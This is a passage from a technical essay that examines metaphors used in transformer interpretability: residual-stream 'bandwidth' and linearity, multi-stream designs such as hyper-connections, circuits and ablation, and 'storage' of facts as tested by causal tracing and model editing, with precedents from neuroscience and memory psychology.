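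Information that persists in the residual stream can still reach later layers at reduced strength, even if no layer cancels any of it, because of normalisation. Suppose the state is (1, 1), and later layers add (0, 6) to make it (1, 7). The first number hasn't changed, but the root mean square has risen from 1 to 5, so the next layer receives 0.2 instead of 1.

"Bandwidth" suggests a telephone line or an internet connection, for which engineers can calculate how much data gets through per second despite the noise. Elhage and colleagues use the word for the number of dimensions in the state. They point out that one MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the state has dimensions. Halfway through a model with 50 such layers, the neurons that have added to the state outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1, and an equal number of later neurons will take input from it. They conclude that bandwidth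 must be "in very high demand".

The ratio is correct, and it means that different layer outputs can add up to the same state. If three layers add *p*(1, 0), *q*(0, 1) and *r*(1, 1) to a state of two numbers, the total (1, 1) could mean that *p* and *q* are 1 or that only *r* is, and no readout of the state can distinguish the two cases. But the number of neurons doesn't measure how much information they carry, since many of them may be zero on a given input or may vary together. With 16 bits per number, a LLaMA state of 5,120 numbers holds at most 81,920 bits. Experiments are needed to find out how many of those bits later layers use.

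"Moving information" between tokens is the least accurate of these images. Moving something removes it from its original place, but attention leaves the source token's state unchanged. "Copying" is a better word, and Elhage and colleagues also use it when they describe particular attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer). But the copy is partial. A head often works with only 64 or 128 numbers, so it can pass on no more than that many independent readouts of a state that has thousands.

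### Two meanings of "linear"

Elhage and colleagues say that the residual stream has a "deeply linear structure". They mean that the state is a sum, each layer begins and ends with a matrix multiplication, and no nonlinearity acts on the sum. Transformers took the idea of adding a layer's output to its input from image networks called ResNets. Elhage and colleagues contrast the two because in ResNets a nonlinearity acts on the sum or on whatever a layer takes from it.

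In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt asks what the stream is supposed to be linear in. A function is linear if adding two inputs adds their outputs and scaling an input scales its output. Each state is linear in the layer outputs because it is their sum. But interpretability researchers often add a vector to the state at one layer and want to know how the state will change several layers later. Hewitt argues that they can't rely on the sum to predict this, because every later layer recomputes its output from the altered state.

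A state with one number is enough to show the difference. Let a layer add max(0, *x* − 1) to *x*:

| Starting *x* | The layer adds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |

When *x* starts at 1, adding 1 to it raises the result by 2, while subtracting 1 lowers the result by only 1. If the result were linear in the number added to *x*, the two changes would be equal and opposite. Yet in every row the result is the starting value plus what the layer added, and Elhage and colleagues' kind of linearity requires only that.

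In the two-number network, this can mislead someone who relies on the table of contributions. The first layer contributed 1 to the "yes" readout. But if a researcher removes that layer's output, the second layer receives (1, 0), computes 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and adds nothing. The readout falls by 3, from 2 to −1. The first layer's direct effect accounts for 1 of that drop, and its indirect effect through the second layer accounts for the other 2. A real transformer has many such indirect effects, some of which pass through attention to other tokens.

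Hewitt also argues that if a sum of outputs makes a network linear, then every network is linear. A network that keeps nothing of its old state can still write the new one as a sum of all its layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 for the latest and 0 for the rest. This shows that being able to write such a sum means little, but the weights of 1 still matter because they give distant layers a direct effect on one another. With weights of 0, there would be no virtual weights between layers that aren't neighbours.

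In his note, Hewitt also rejects the terms "linear read" and "linear write". Starting with a matrix multiplication doesn't make a function linear, since an MLP can go on to approximate very complicated functions. His case against "linear write" depends partly on the model's design. His formula for the MLP normalises the output, so the result isn't even a weighted sum of the last matrix's columns. In the design described earlier, normalisation comes before the MLP, and the output is such a weighted sum. Hewitt says that this would be "mildly interesting", but the weights would still depend nonlinearly on the state.

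The dispute matters for methods such as the logit lens, which applies the final readouts to a state from the middle of the model to find out what the model would predict at that point. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* says that the additive structure facilitates this method. Hewitt argues that the structure can't justify it, because that would require a linear relation between the middle layers and the last one. He accepts that adding vectors often works in practice, and suspects that training with residual connections favours functions for which it works. He advises judging each method by its results. So "the residual stream is linear" is safe as a statement about how the terms combine, but not as a basis for predicting what a change to the stream will do.

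### A precedent in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have long argued over a similar metaphor. Many speak of a neural code, in which neurons communicate properties of the world to the brain as spikes, or electrical pulses. Brette (2018) argued in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* that this metaphor is often misleading. When a neuron's firing varies with a property that an experimenter controls, inferring the property from the firing requires details of the experiment that the firing doesn't contain. He also objected that the metaphor suggests a causal chain from stimulus to response, while causation in the brain is circular.

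More than twenty commentaries followed. In his reply, *Neural coding* (2019), Brette allowed that "a neuron encodes a stimulus" can be a literal report of a correlation. It becomes a metaphor when people add that the brain "reads" or "decodes" the code. Experimenters can decode spikes because they know both the spikes and the stimuli. If the brain also needs a reader, then how that reader understands the code needs explaining, and the explanation may require another reader, and so on without end. Brette thinks we should use communication metaphors only for communication problems, such as how the optic nerve carries signals from the eye through a bottleneck.

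Harnad (2019), in *Codes, communication and cognition*, agreed that a code with a reader in the head would be a bad theory, but thought Brette was arguing for something his readers already believed. Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, defended dividing a system into parts with separate functions, which they consider essential to building models of the brain.

Some of Brette's objections don't apply to transformers. "Reading" here means multiplying by a known matrix, which requires no understanding, so there is no endless series of readers. The layers also form a chain during a single run. But his distinction between the experimenter and the organism applies very well. If a researcher uses a probe on a middle state to detect that the text is in French, the researcher has decoded the language, but this doesn't show that any later layer uses that information.

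The exchange also bears on whether scientists need such images to make discoveries. One commentator, Garson, argued that the physiologist Edgar Adrian could hardly have asked how a neuron's firing depends on a stimulus without the idea of a code. Brette replied that other scientists ask similar questions without mentioning codes, such as how rain depends on air pressure. Likewise, one can ask how layer 3 affects layer 20 without mentioning a channel. Elhage and colleagues credit their progress on small models to a new, mathematically equivalent description of transformers, but that description included the expanded equations as well as the images.

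### When there is no single sum

Some recent models no longer add everything into one vector. Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, keep *n* vectors for each token instead of one, and call each of them a stream. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, write the update as

$$x_{l+1} = H^{\text{res}}_l x_l + (H^{\text{post}}_l)^\top f_l(H^{\text{pre}}_l x_l)$$

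Here $x_l$ is a table with one row for each stream. $H^{\text{pre}}$ combines the rows into a single input for the layer, $H^{\text{post}}$ distributes the layer's output among them, and $H^{\text{res}}$ mixes the rows. The program computes the entries of all three partly from the current state.

This design gives another reason not to equate dimensions with capacity. Suppose $H^{\text{pre}}$ always takes a plain average, $H^{\text{post}}$ gives every stream the full output, and $H^{\text{res}}$ changes nothing. The layers then receive only the average, which follows the ordinary equation for a single sum. With four streams, such a model has four times the "bandwidth" but computes the same thing as a model with one. In preliminary experiments, Xie and colleagues started from these fixed settings and let training adjust them. Learning $H^{\text{res}}$ alone reduced the model's prediction error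 (its loss) by 0.022, and learning all three reduced it by 0.027.

The mixing also caused a problem, because an early layer's output is multiplied by many mixing matrices as it passes through later layers. In a model with 27 billion weights, Xie and colleagues found that the product of these matrices could magnify its input by up to about 3,000 times, which they call "exploding residual streams". Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, requires each mixing matrix to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that each add up to 1. ("Manifold" refers to the set of all such matrices.) This reduced the maximum magnification to about 1.6, which is slightly above 1 because the program only approximates the constraint. The resulting model beat an ordinary one by 1 to 7 points on each of eight tests, and training took 6.7% longer. DeepSeek has since used the method in its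 V4 models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

In these models, information can fade even if no layer deletes it. Suppose two streams hold the numbers 4 and 0, and the mixing matrix has rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). One round of mixing gives 3 and 1, and another gives 2.5 and 1.5. If the layers add nothing, each round halves the difference between the streams but keeps their total at 4, because each column of the matrix adds up to 1. So the total across streams is still a running sum of layer outputs, each with some weight, although no single stream is such a sum.

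Attention residuals, a method from the developers of the Kimi models, depart further from the original definition. Each layer receives a weighted sum of the embedding and earlier outputs, with positive weights that add up to 1 and are computed for each token. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), this lets the model learn which outputs to read from but requires storing them all. To reduce that storage, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a large language model, groups the layers into blocks of eight. Outputs within a block are still added without these weights, and later layers apply the weights to each finished block's total.

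All these designs can be compared by asking what number multiplies an earlier layer's output when it reaches a later layer:

| Design | The multiplier |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Always 1 |
| Hyper-connections, with or without the constraint | $H^{\text{pre}}$ of the later layer × all the mixing matrices in between × $H^{\text{post}}$ of the earlier layer, which comes to a single number |
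| Attention residuals | A share between 0 and 1 |

Virtual weights therefore still exist, but they are now the product $W_I W_O$ times this multiplier. In the newer designs the multiplier can change with every input, so a researcher can no longer calculate the virtual weights from the model's file alone.

The vocabulary has changed along with the equations. "Stream" is now often plural, and "memory" is more common. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) treats the residual stream as a "depth memory" and describes past outputs as individually addressable. The memory description is closer to literal here than it was for the single sum, because the program keeps separate lists that a later layer can weight. An output that one layer ignores is still available in full to the next. *Depth Memory* (2026) informally extends this reading to hyper-connections, where the program keeps mixtures from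 which it may not be possible to recover the separate outputs.

*Ablate and Rescue* (2026) says that most interpretability techniques assume a single residual stream and don't transfer directly to models with several. In practice, though, having several streams may change less than the design suggests. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) cites earlier findings that trained mixing matrices often hardly mix the streams, and that one stream tends to dominate. It also cites evidence that two streams can hold similar vectors while only one of them has much influence on the output.

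Engineers can also deliberately give the streams different jobs. McCormick wondered whether a transformer would work better with one stream for predicting the next word and another for internal bookkeeping. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) tries something similar by training different streams towards different objectives. In such a model, "which stream" means which row of a table a layer uses, and the choice of row can affect what the model predicts.

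## Circuits

Virtual weights show how one layer's output can affect another layer. Even a small transformer has thousands of such connections. Researchers often claim that a few of them, which they call a circuit, produce a particular behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right mark.

### Four meanings of the word

In electrical engineering, a circuit is a closed loop of conductors that can carry a current. Cutting a simple loop anywhere stops the current everywhere in it.

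Complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem requires, use "circuit" for something that needs no wires. A Boolean circuit is a set of logic gates, each of which computes true or false from the inputs or the results of earlier gates. It contains no loops, because no gate can depend on its own result. For example, a circuit for XOR, which is true when exactly one of *x* and *y* is true, can compute "*x* or *y*" and "*x* and *y*", then check that the first is true and the second is false. "Circuit" is literal here, as "field of force" is in physics.

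In biology, a neural circuit is a group of connected nerve cells that together perform a function, such as a reflex. The connections are physical, and many form loops.

The interpretability sense comes from *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Olah and colleagues on image networks. Barez and colleagues say its research programme treats networks as interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to neuroscience, but its definition is closer to the Boolean one. That definition starts from the computational graph, whose nodes are all the values a network computes and whose edges are the direct dependencies between them. A circuit is a part of this graph that connects at least some inputs to some outputs and is supposedly responsible for the behaviour in question.

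A network with five nodes can compute XOR if its inputs are 0 or 1:

| Node | Computation | Depends directly on |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | input | nothing |
| *y* | input | nothing |
| *p* | ReLU(*x* + *y*) | *x*, *y* |
| *q* | ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1) | *x*, *y* |
| *r* | *p* − 2*q* | *p*, *q* |

With inputs 1 and 0, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so the output *r* is 1. With two 1s, *p* is 2 and *q* is 1, so *r* is 0.

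People would usually draw this network as five dots and six arrows. Moving *p* to the other side of the page would change the drawing but not the table, whereas deleting *q* from the formula for *r* would change what the network computes. A "path" from *x* to *r* means only that *r* depends on *p* and *p* depends on *x*, so the word passes the restatement test. The last column of the table contains all the information that the arrows do.

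### QK and OV circuits

Elhage and colleagues also use "circuit" for certain products of matrices. An attention head has to determine how much of its attention each earlier token gets, and what to add to the current token's state as a result. One can rewrite the score of the current token $i$ with token $j$ as

$$(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two tokens' states. The query and key matrices affect the score only through their product, $W_Q^\top W_K$. If $A_{ij}$ is the resulting share, the head adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ to the state of token $i$. The value and output matrices also matter only through their product, $W_O W_V$.

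In a model with one attention layer and no MLP, each $x_j$ is simply the embedding $W_E t_j$ of a token. One can therefore extend both products until they begin and end with tokens:

$$\text{QK circuit: } W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E \qquad \text{OV circuit: } W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

The QK and OV tables each have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. A QK entry is the attention score from one token to another. An OV entry is how much full attention to one token would raise the readout for another as the next token. Like virtual weights, these entries stay the same under every linear change of coordinates described earlier, even those that alter the angles between keys.

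The algebra also implies that heads will make certain mistakes. A head's effect on the next token is a share multiplied by an OV entry. The QK table determines the share from the earlier and current tokens, while the OV entry depends on the earlier and next tokens. Suppose a head has learned to raise "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". It must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at", because the OV entries for "keep" are the same whichever word is current. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in trained one-layer models. But with 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so they could examine only the largest ones and some summary statistics.

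### A sum of paths

The same model's readouts for token $i$ can be written as a sum in which every term begins with a token and ends with the readouts:

$$W_U\Big(W_E t_i + \sum_{h,j} A^h_{ij} W^h_O W^h_V W_E t_j\Big) = W_U W_E t_i + \sum_{h,j} A^h_{ij}\, W_U W^h_O W^h_V W_E t_j$$

The sum runs over all heads $h$ and all tokens $j$ up to the current one. Elhage and colleagues call this the path expansion. The term without a head is the direct path from the previous section, and each other term is a path through one head.

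A second layer multiplies the number of terms, just as (1 + *a*)(1 + *b*) expands to 1 + *a* + *b* + *ab*. With 12 heads in each layer, there is one direct term, 24 terms with a single head and 144 with one head from each layer, making 169 in all. In the small two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, the terms with two heads tended not to matter much. A model with 96 layers would have 2⁹⁶ terms even if each layer had only one head, which is too many to inspect one at a time.

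The expansion also treats the attention shares as given, although they depend on the input. Elhage and colleagues justify this by imagining two runs of the model. The first run records the shares, and the second reuses them, which makes the readouts a linear function of the tokens. How the shares arise is then a separate question, and often the more interesting one in a two-layer model, because first-layer heads can change the second layer's queries and keys. Elhage and colleagues left out MLPs because they had much less success in understanding them.

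### One behaviour, many circuits

A doorbell's wiring diagram shows the only set of wires that rings the bell. A similar diagram of a language model may lead readers to conclude that the model also has one fixed part that produces a given behaviour. Researchers draw this conclusion too, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) quotes several influential papers that present their task as finding "the" subgraph responsible for a behaviour.

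Méloux and colleagues tested the assumption on a network small enough to check completely. It computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tested every possible circuit by removing everything outside it, and found 85 that still gave the right answer every time. Some of these may be smaller circuits with a few harmless connections added, since the search didn't require a circuit to be minimal.

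Méloux and colleagues then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate. In the five-node network, *p* takes the values 0, 1 and 2. One could call it an "or" gate by counting every value above 0 as true, or an "and" gate by counting only 2. But if *p* were an "and" gate, it would duplicate *q*, and the labels could not explain why *r* differs between the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0). They rejected inconsistent labels like these, but the 85 circuits still had an average of about 536 acceptable sets of labels each. In further experiments with hidden layers of two to five neurons, no network had exactly one labelled circuit.

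Networks trained to compute several functions at once had fewer valid explanations, so a language model, which performs many tasks, might also have fewer. Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2, using a task called indirect object identification. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should assign a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John". They searched for a set of edges that could do this with all other edges set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first set. Both circuits got every answer right. They had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96.

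The circuits from twenty searches with the penalty all shared 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit. The penalty explains little of the small overlap, because twenty searches that differed only in random starting values had just 20 edges in common. Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, distinct circuits must exist. The proof treats the output as approximately a sum of contributions from the edges. If four edges contribute 1, 2, 3 and 4, then 1 and 4 give the same total as 2 and 3. With tens of thousands of edges, there are so many subsets that some very different ones must have nearly equal totals, and small differences don't matter if the correct answer scores well above the others.

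Each of these circuits can do the task when everything else is set to zero, but this does not show that the intact model computes the answer in two separate ways. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, along with the rest of the model, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about as good as guessing, so the circuits do not act as backups for each other.

Other evidence suggests that a few edges can be very important. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models distinguish living from non-living things, and ranked the edges by their estimated importance. Replacing the values on the top 20 edges with those from a contrasting input removed more than 90% of the behaviour in every model. The paper calls this a "compact necessary core", although the circuits sufficient for the task were often large. Many different circuits can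 be sufficient even when there is a necessary core, provided that they all use enough of it.

Chen and colleagues found something similar to a core in GPT-2, a chain of three edges that by itself got 86.7% of answers right. When they barred circuits from including this chain, they could not find a good circuit for the whole task, but they could find one for each of two sentence patterns. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy above 99%, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The difference is puzzling because removing one edge already breaks the chain.

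The wording of the input matters for other tasks too. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that tested whether GPT-2 small matched singular and plural verbs to their subjects. The circuits formed two groups by sentence pattern, with a lot of overlap within each group and almost none between them. Some variation in earlier studies came from the search method, since an improved method gave more consistent results on new samples of the same sentences. But the model may have no single circuit for subject-verb agreement, even if it has a fairly stable one for each sentence pattern.

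### Switching off the rest

To test a circuit, a researcher replaces the values outside it. This is called ablation, and the result depends on the replacement values. Suppose someone claims that *x*, *y*, *p* and *r* form a sufficient circuit in the five-node network for inputs with at most one 1. If *q* is set to zero, the circuit gives the right outputs. If *q* is set to 0.25, its average over all four possible inputs, every output is too low by 0.5. If *q* is set to its value for the input (1, 1), every output is too low by 2. The network is the same in each case, so "sufficient" has no definite meaning until the researcher says what replaces *q*.

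Chen and colleagues measured this effect with ACDC, a standard program that removes edges one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold. The circuits in GPT-2 averaged 353 edges when the program replaced the removed values with those from another input, and 2,195 when it replaced them with zeros at the same threshold.

Ablation can make neurons look relevant to a question when they hold no information about it. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small model two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons therefore passed a common check. But replacing their values with those from a question about a different capital had almost no effect. They held nearly the same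 values for every question, so zeroing them removed something like a constant that the calculation relied on, rather than information about a particular capital.

Yavuz's study was partly a response to a demonstration by Goodfire. In it, the language model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answered "Simba" after researchers removed 18 neurons. Yavuz did not test those neurons, but built similar riddles for three much smaller models. Yavuz then set 12 neurons to the values they had for an easier question whose answer was the intermediate step, such as Simba. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases.

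A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer. This is a small study by one person, and the cutoff for "less sure" was chosen after some of the results were known. Still, a report that "these 18 neurons" produce an answer doesn't show whether four of them, or a different four, would have been enough.

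### Graphs of a substitute network

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so even a correct circuit of neurons is hard to interpret. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which avoid this problem by describing a replacement model. The researchers train a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, whose units are easier to interpret. An attribution graph then shows how much each active unit contributes to other units and to the output for one prompt. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) report in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the method works on commercial models and many behaviours, but doesn't fully explain how attention heads compute their attention weights. They also warn that the graphs may partly reflect the substitute rather than the original model.

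The five-node network shows how this could happen. Suppose its substitute computes

$$s = \text{ReLU}(x - y), \qquad t = \text{ReLU}(y - x), \qquad r = s + t$$

The substitute gives the right output for all four inputs, and its drawing has the same five dots and six arrows. Its units are also easier to name, since *s* means "only *x*" and *t* means "only *y*". But for the input (1, 1), the substitute outputs 0 because *s* and *t* are both 0, while the original outputs 0 because 2 − 2 = 0. Setting *q* to zero in the original changes its output for (1, 1) to 2, which the substitute's graph gives no reason to expect. The two networks also disagree on inputs outside the original four, such as (0.5, 0.5), where the original outputs 1 and the substitute outputs 0.

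A graph of the substitute is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers can test it by changing the original model's internal states to match a change in the graph. Goodfire used such a graph to help find its 18 neurons, then intervened on the original model.

### Networks with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the original network easier to read so that no substitute would be needed. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task with the rest of the network fixed at its average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted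 code equally well.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A Python string can begin with a single or a double quotation mark, but it must end with the same one. An early MLP computes two numbers for each token. The first is positive for either kind of opening mark, and an attention head uses it in the key, so the last token attends to the place where the string began. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. The same head uses this number in the value, so it adds the type of mark to the last token's state. Gao and colleagues checked these roles by changing the numbers.

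Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long nested list would make the model close too few brackets. The full model made that mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This correct prediction about new cases is much better evidence for the circuit than a good fit to the cases used to find it.

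The string circuit fits the image of a small, separate part fairly well. Its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine that the circuit uses. The bracket circuit is less self-contained. The components that Gao and colleagues interpreted have 283 such connections, and the parts they left out have another 1,217. They studied three circuits in detail, chosen partly because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

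*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports the approach at the level of single weights. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, unlike in ordinary models, where one weight can contribute differently to many circuits. But Wu and colleagues tested OpenAI's sparse models and found that different phrasings of a task still used different circuits. Greater sparsity increased the overlap between those circuits, but it increased the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks about as much. The network may simply be reusing its few remaining connections for more tasks.

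The zeros also depend on coordinates. Rotating the running sum would make most of them nonzero, even in a model whose outputs the rotation left unchanged, and the circuit would then have many more than nine edges. The short circuit describes the network in the coordinates that its training favoured. This doesn't make the circuit less useful, but it means that the edge count fails the invariance test.

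Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. The researchers have also begun to train sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with learned translations between the two sets of internal states. In an early test, they changed the number that represents the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark.

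### Whether one decomposition is the right one

Researchers sometimes describe their goal as "carving neural networks at their joints", a phrase that goes back to Plato. Williams and colleagues object that this image implies a single natural way to divide a network, which they call the "One True Decomposition". Biologists explain an animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. The movement of ions can explain why a nerve cell fires, and the firing can in turn help explain behaviour. Williams and colleagues recommend the same pluralism for networks. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and the answer may vary with the researcher's purpose.

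This answers the worry about multiple circuits only in part. Descriptions of attention heads and of single weights can both be true, as can descriptions of organs and cells. But Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour, at the same level and by the same standards. If one explanation labels a neuron "or" and another labels it "and", a difference in purpose doesn't reconcile them. Méloux and colleagues consider stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They also accept that a researcher who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

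Prediction and control are still demanding tests of a circuit. In one case, Wu and colleagues took a circuit that favoured plural verbs in one sentence and used it to change the model's behaviour on another, but the model became more likely to choose a singular verb.

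## Stored in the weights: container descriptions

A circuit diagram shows which parts of a network depend on which others. Researchers often go further and say that one part holds the knowledge a behaviour needs. For example, they say that an early MLP "stores" a fact and a later attention head "retrieves" it. Psychologists have long described human memory in similar terms, and some have studied how those terms affected their research.

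### The storehouse in psychology

In *Implicit and explicit memory models*, Roediger (1979) observed that people usually talk about the mind as a space that holds memories the way a room holds objects, and about remembering as a search through that space. He argued that almost every explicit theory of memory made the same assumptions.

Some theories were openly spatial. Landauer (1975), in *Memory Without Organization*, modelled memory as a three-dimensional space with many evenly spread places for data. Whatever the data are about, those that arrive at about the same time go to nearby places, and retrieval searches an expanding sphere. Atkinson and Shiffrin, in *Some Speculations on Storage and Retrieval Processes in Long-Term Memory*, asked whether, how and where to store incoming information, and allowed that a single memory might occupy many places.

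Roediger also presented some nonspatial approaches, which he said were not yet very popular. In one nonspatial comparison, the psychologist David Wechsler likened memories to melodies on a piano. A piano's strings and hammers produce a melody when someone strikes certain keys in a certain order, but nobody expects to find the melody inside a silent piano.

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Memory metaphors and the real-life/laboratory controversy*, argued that the choice of metaphor affects what researchers measure. If memory is a storehouse, the natural question is how many items are left in it. In a typical experiment, people learn a list of words and the experimenter counts how many they recall. The score is the same whether someone recalls "hat" and forgets "gun" or the other way round, and most studies of this kind ignore words the person wrongly adds.

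A court hearing a witness cares more about whether the testimony is true than about how much the witness remembers. For such cases Koriat and Goldsmith proposed a correspondence metaphor, which treats a memory as a description of a past event. Forgetting is then a loss of accuracy as well as a loss of items. In their reply to commentators, *The correspondence metaphor of memory: Right, wrong, or useful?* (1996), they stress that the metaphor is useful to researchers.

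The same choice arises for language models. Suppose two models each get 100 questions. The first answers 60 correctly and 40 wrongly, while the second answers 60 correctly and declines the rest. Both score 60 on a count of stored facts, but if we measure how far to trust what each model asserts, the first scores 60% and the second 100%.

### A fact as a disposition

Suppose a researcher reports that "the fact that Paris is the capital of France is stored in layer 17". Layer 17 consists of matrices of numbers, none of which is a sentence about Paris. The report can still be true if it describes a disposition, which is how a thing would behave under certain conditions. Sugar is soluble because of what it does in water, and nobody looks for the solubility in one corner of the lump. The report then makes two claims:

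- With the model's present weights, prompts that ask for the capital of France yield "Paris".
- Certain changes to the weights of layer 17 change that answer and leave most other answers alone.

Both claims are testable, and neither mentions a container, since "layer 17" names a stage of the computation. But the container schema can also lead readers to conclusions that don't follow from these claims. For example, an object in one drawer isn't in another, and replacing it requires opening the right drawer.

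A hypothetical network shows how this reasoning can go wrong. Its state has six numbers, which its designer labelled France, Italy, Paris, Rome, Seine and Tiber. An input about France sets the France number to 1 and the others to 0. The first layer adds the France number to the Paris number and the Italy number to the Rome number. The second layer adds the Paris number to the Seine number and the Rome number to the Tiber number. The larger of the Paris and Rome numbers gives the capital, and the larger of the Seine and Tiber numbers gives the river that runs through it.

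When the input is France, the first layer raises the Paris number to 1 and the second raises the Seine number to 1. Removing the first layer's connection from France to Paris eliminates the answer about the capital, but removing the whole second layer doesn't change that answer. If the fact about the capital is stored anywhere, it must be in the first layer.

Suppose a programmer wants the network to give Rome as the capital of France. The programmer could make the first layer add the France number to Rome instead of Paris. Or they could leave the first layer unchanged and add a second-layer neuron that subtracts the France number from Paris and adds it to Rome.

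| Version of the network | Capital of France | River through the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Paris | Seine |
| After the edit to the first layer | Rome | Tiber |
| After the edit to the second layer | Rome | Seine |

Both edits change the capital, even though the second layer had no role in the original answer. They affect the river differently, because the second layer computes all its outputs from the state it receives, in which the Paris number is still 1. To choose between the edits, the programmer has to know which other answers should change, and the description "stored in the first layer" doesn't include that information.

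The network also can't answer the reverse question, because nothing raises the France number when the input sets only the Paris number to 1. A reader could answer both questions from a library book that stated the fact, but a disposition to output "Paris" after "France" is different from the reverse disposition.

### Locating and editing facts

In 2021, Geva and colleagues tested the idea that an MLP is a key-value store, in which each neuron's input weights are a key and its output weights are the value. They found that, in a trained language model, keys responded to recognisable patterns in the text, and values in the later layers tended to favour words likely to come next.

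In 2022, Meng and colleagues searched for individual facts with a method called causal tracing. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its internal states. They then reran the prompt with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model lost the answer, "Seattle". Keeping the noise, they put back some of the saved states and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned. The results pointed to MLPs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues then edited the weights of one such MLP and made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

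*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that one can change a fact by editing weights in a different place from where tracing locates it. Tracing gave no insight into which MLP layer was best to edit when replacing one fact with another. This casts doubt on the natural assumption that the earlier edits worked because tracing had found the right layer. The paper also tested variants of the task, including erasing a fact and amplifying it. For one variant, success was related to the tracing results, but the choice of layer alone predicted success far better. The container image therefore fails the inference test on a practical point, since the expectation that location would guide editing had motivated earlier work on editing methods.

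One possible reason is that tracing restores an internal state, while editing changes weights. The restored state may already include the results of many earlier layers, so restoring it can show that the information needed for "Seattle" is available at that stage without showing which weights produced it. In the six-number network, restoring either the input or the state after the first layer brings back the answer "Paris".

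*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines the converse question of whether a successful edit shows that the edited place was responsible for the behaviour. In the six-number network it doesn't, because the edit to the second layer succeeds completely. To support a claim about location, a researcher would at least have to show that equally careful edits elsewhere fail.

People who know these results still commonly use storage language. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, uses it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited to one of its studies. His example is the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the model combines that token with the previous one, "Michael", and uses the result as a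 key. The MLPs then act as "essentially a database lookup" and produce "basketball" along with other associations, such as "Chicago". This happens before the model has processed the words that ask about a sport, and later layers select the relevant association.

In plain terms, the MLPs add vectors to the state at the token "Jordan", from which later layers can read "basketball" and "Chicago". This description keeps the testable part of Nanda's account, that a probe should detect "basketball" before the word "sport" appears. The word "database" also implies a record with separate fields that someone could list, delete or search in either direction. The editing experiments give reason to doubt that implication.

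### Packing features into a state

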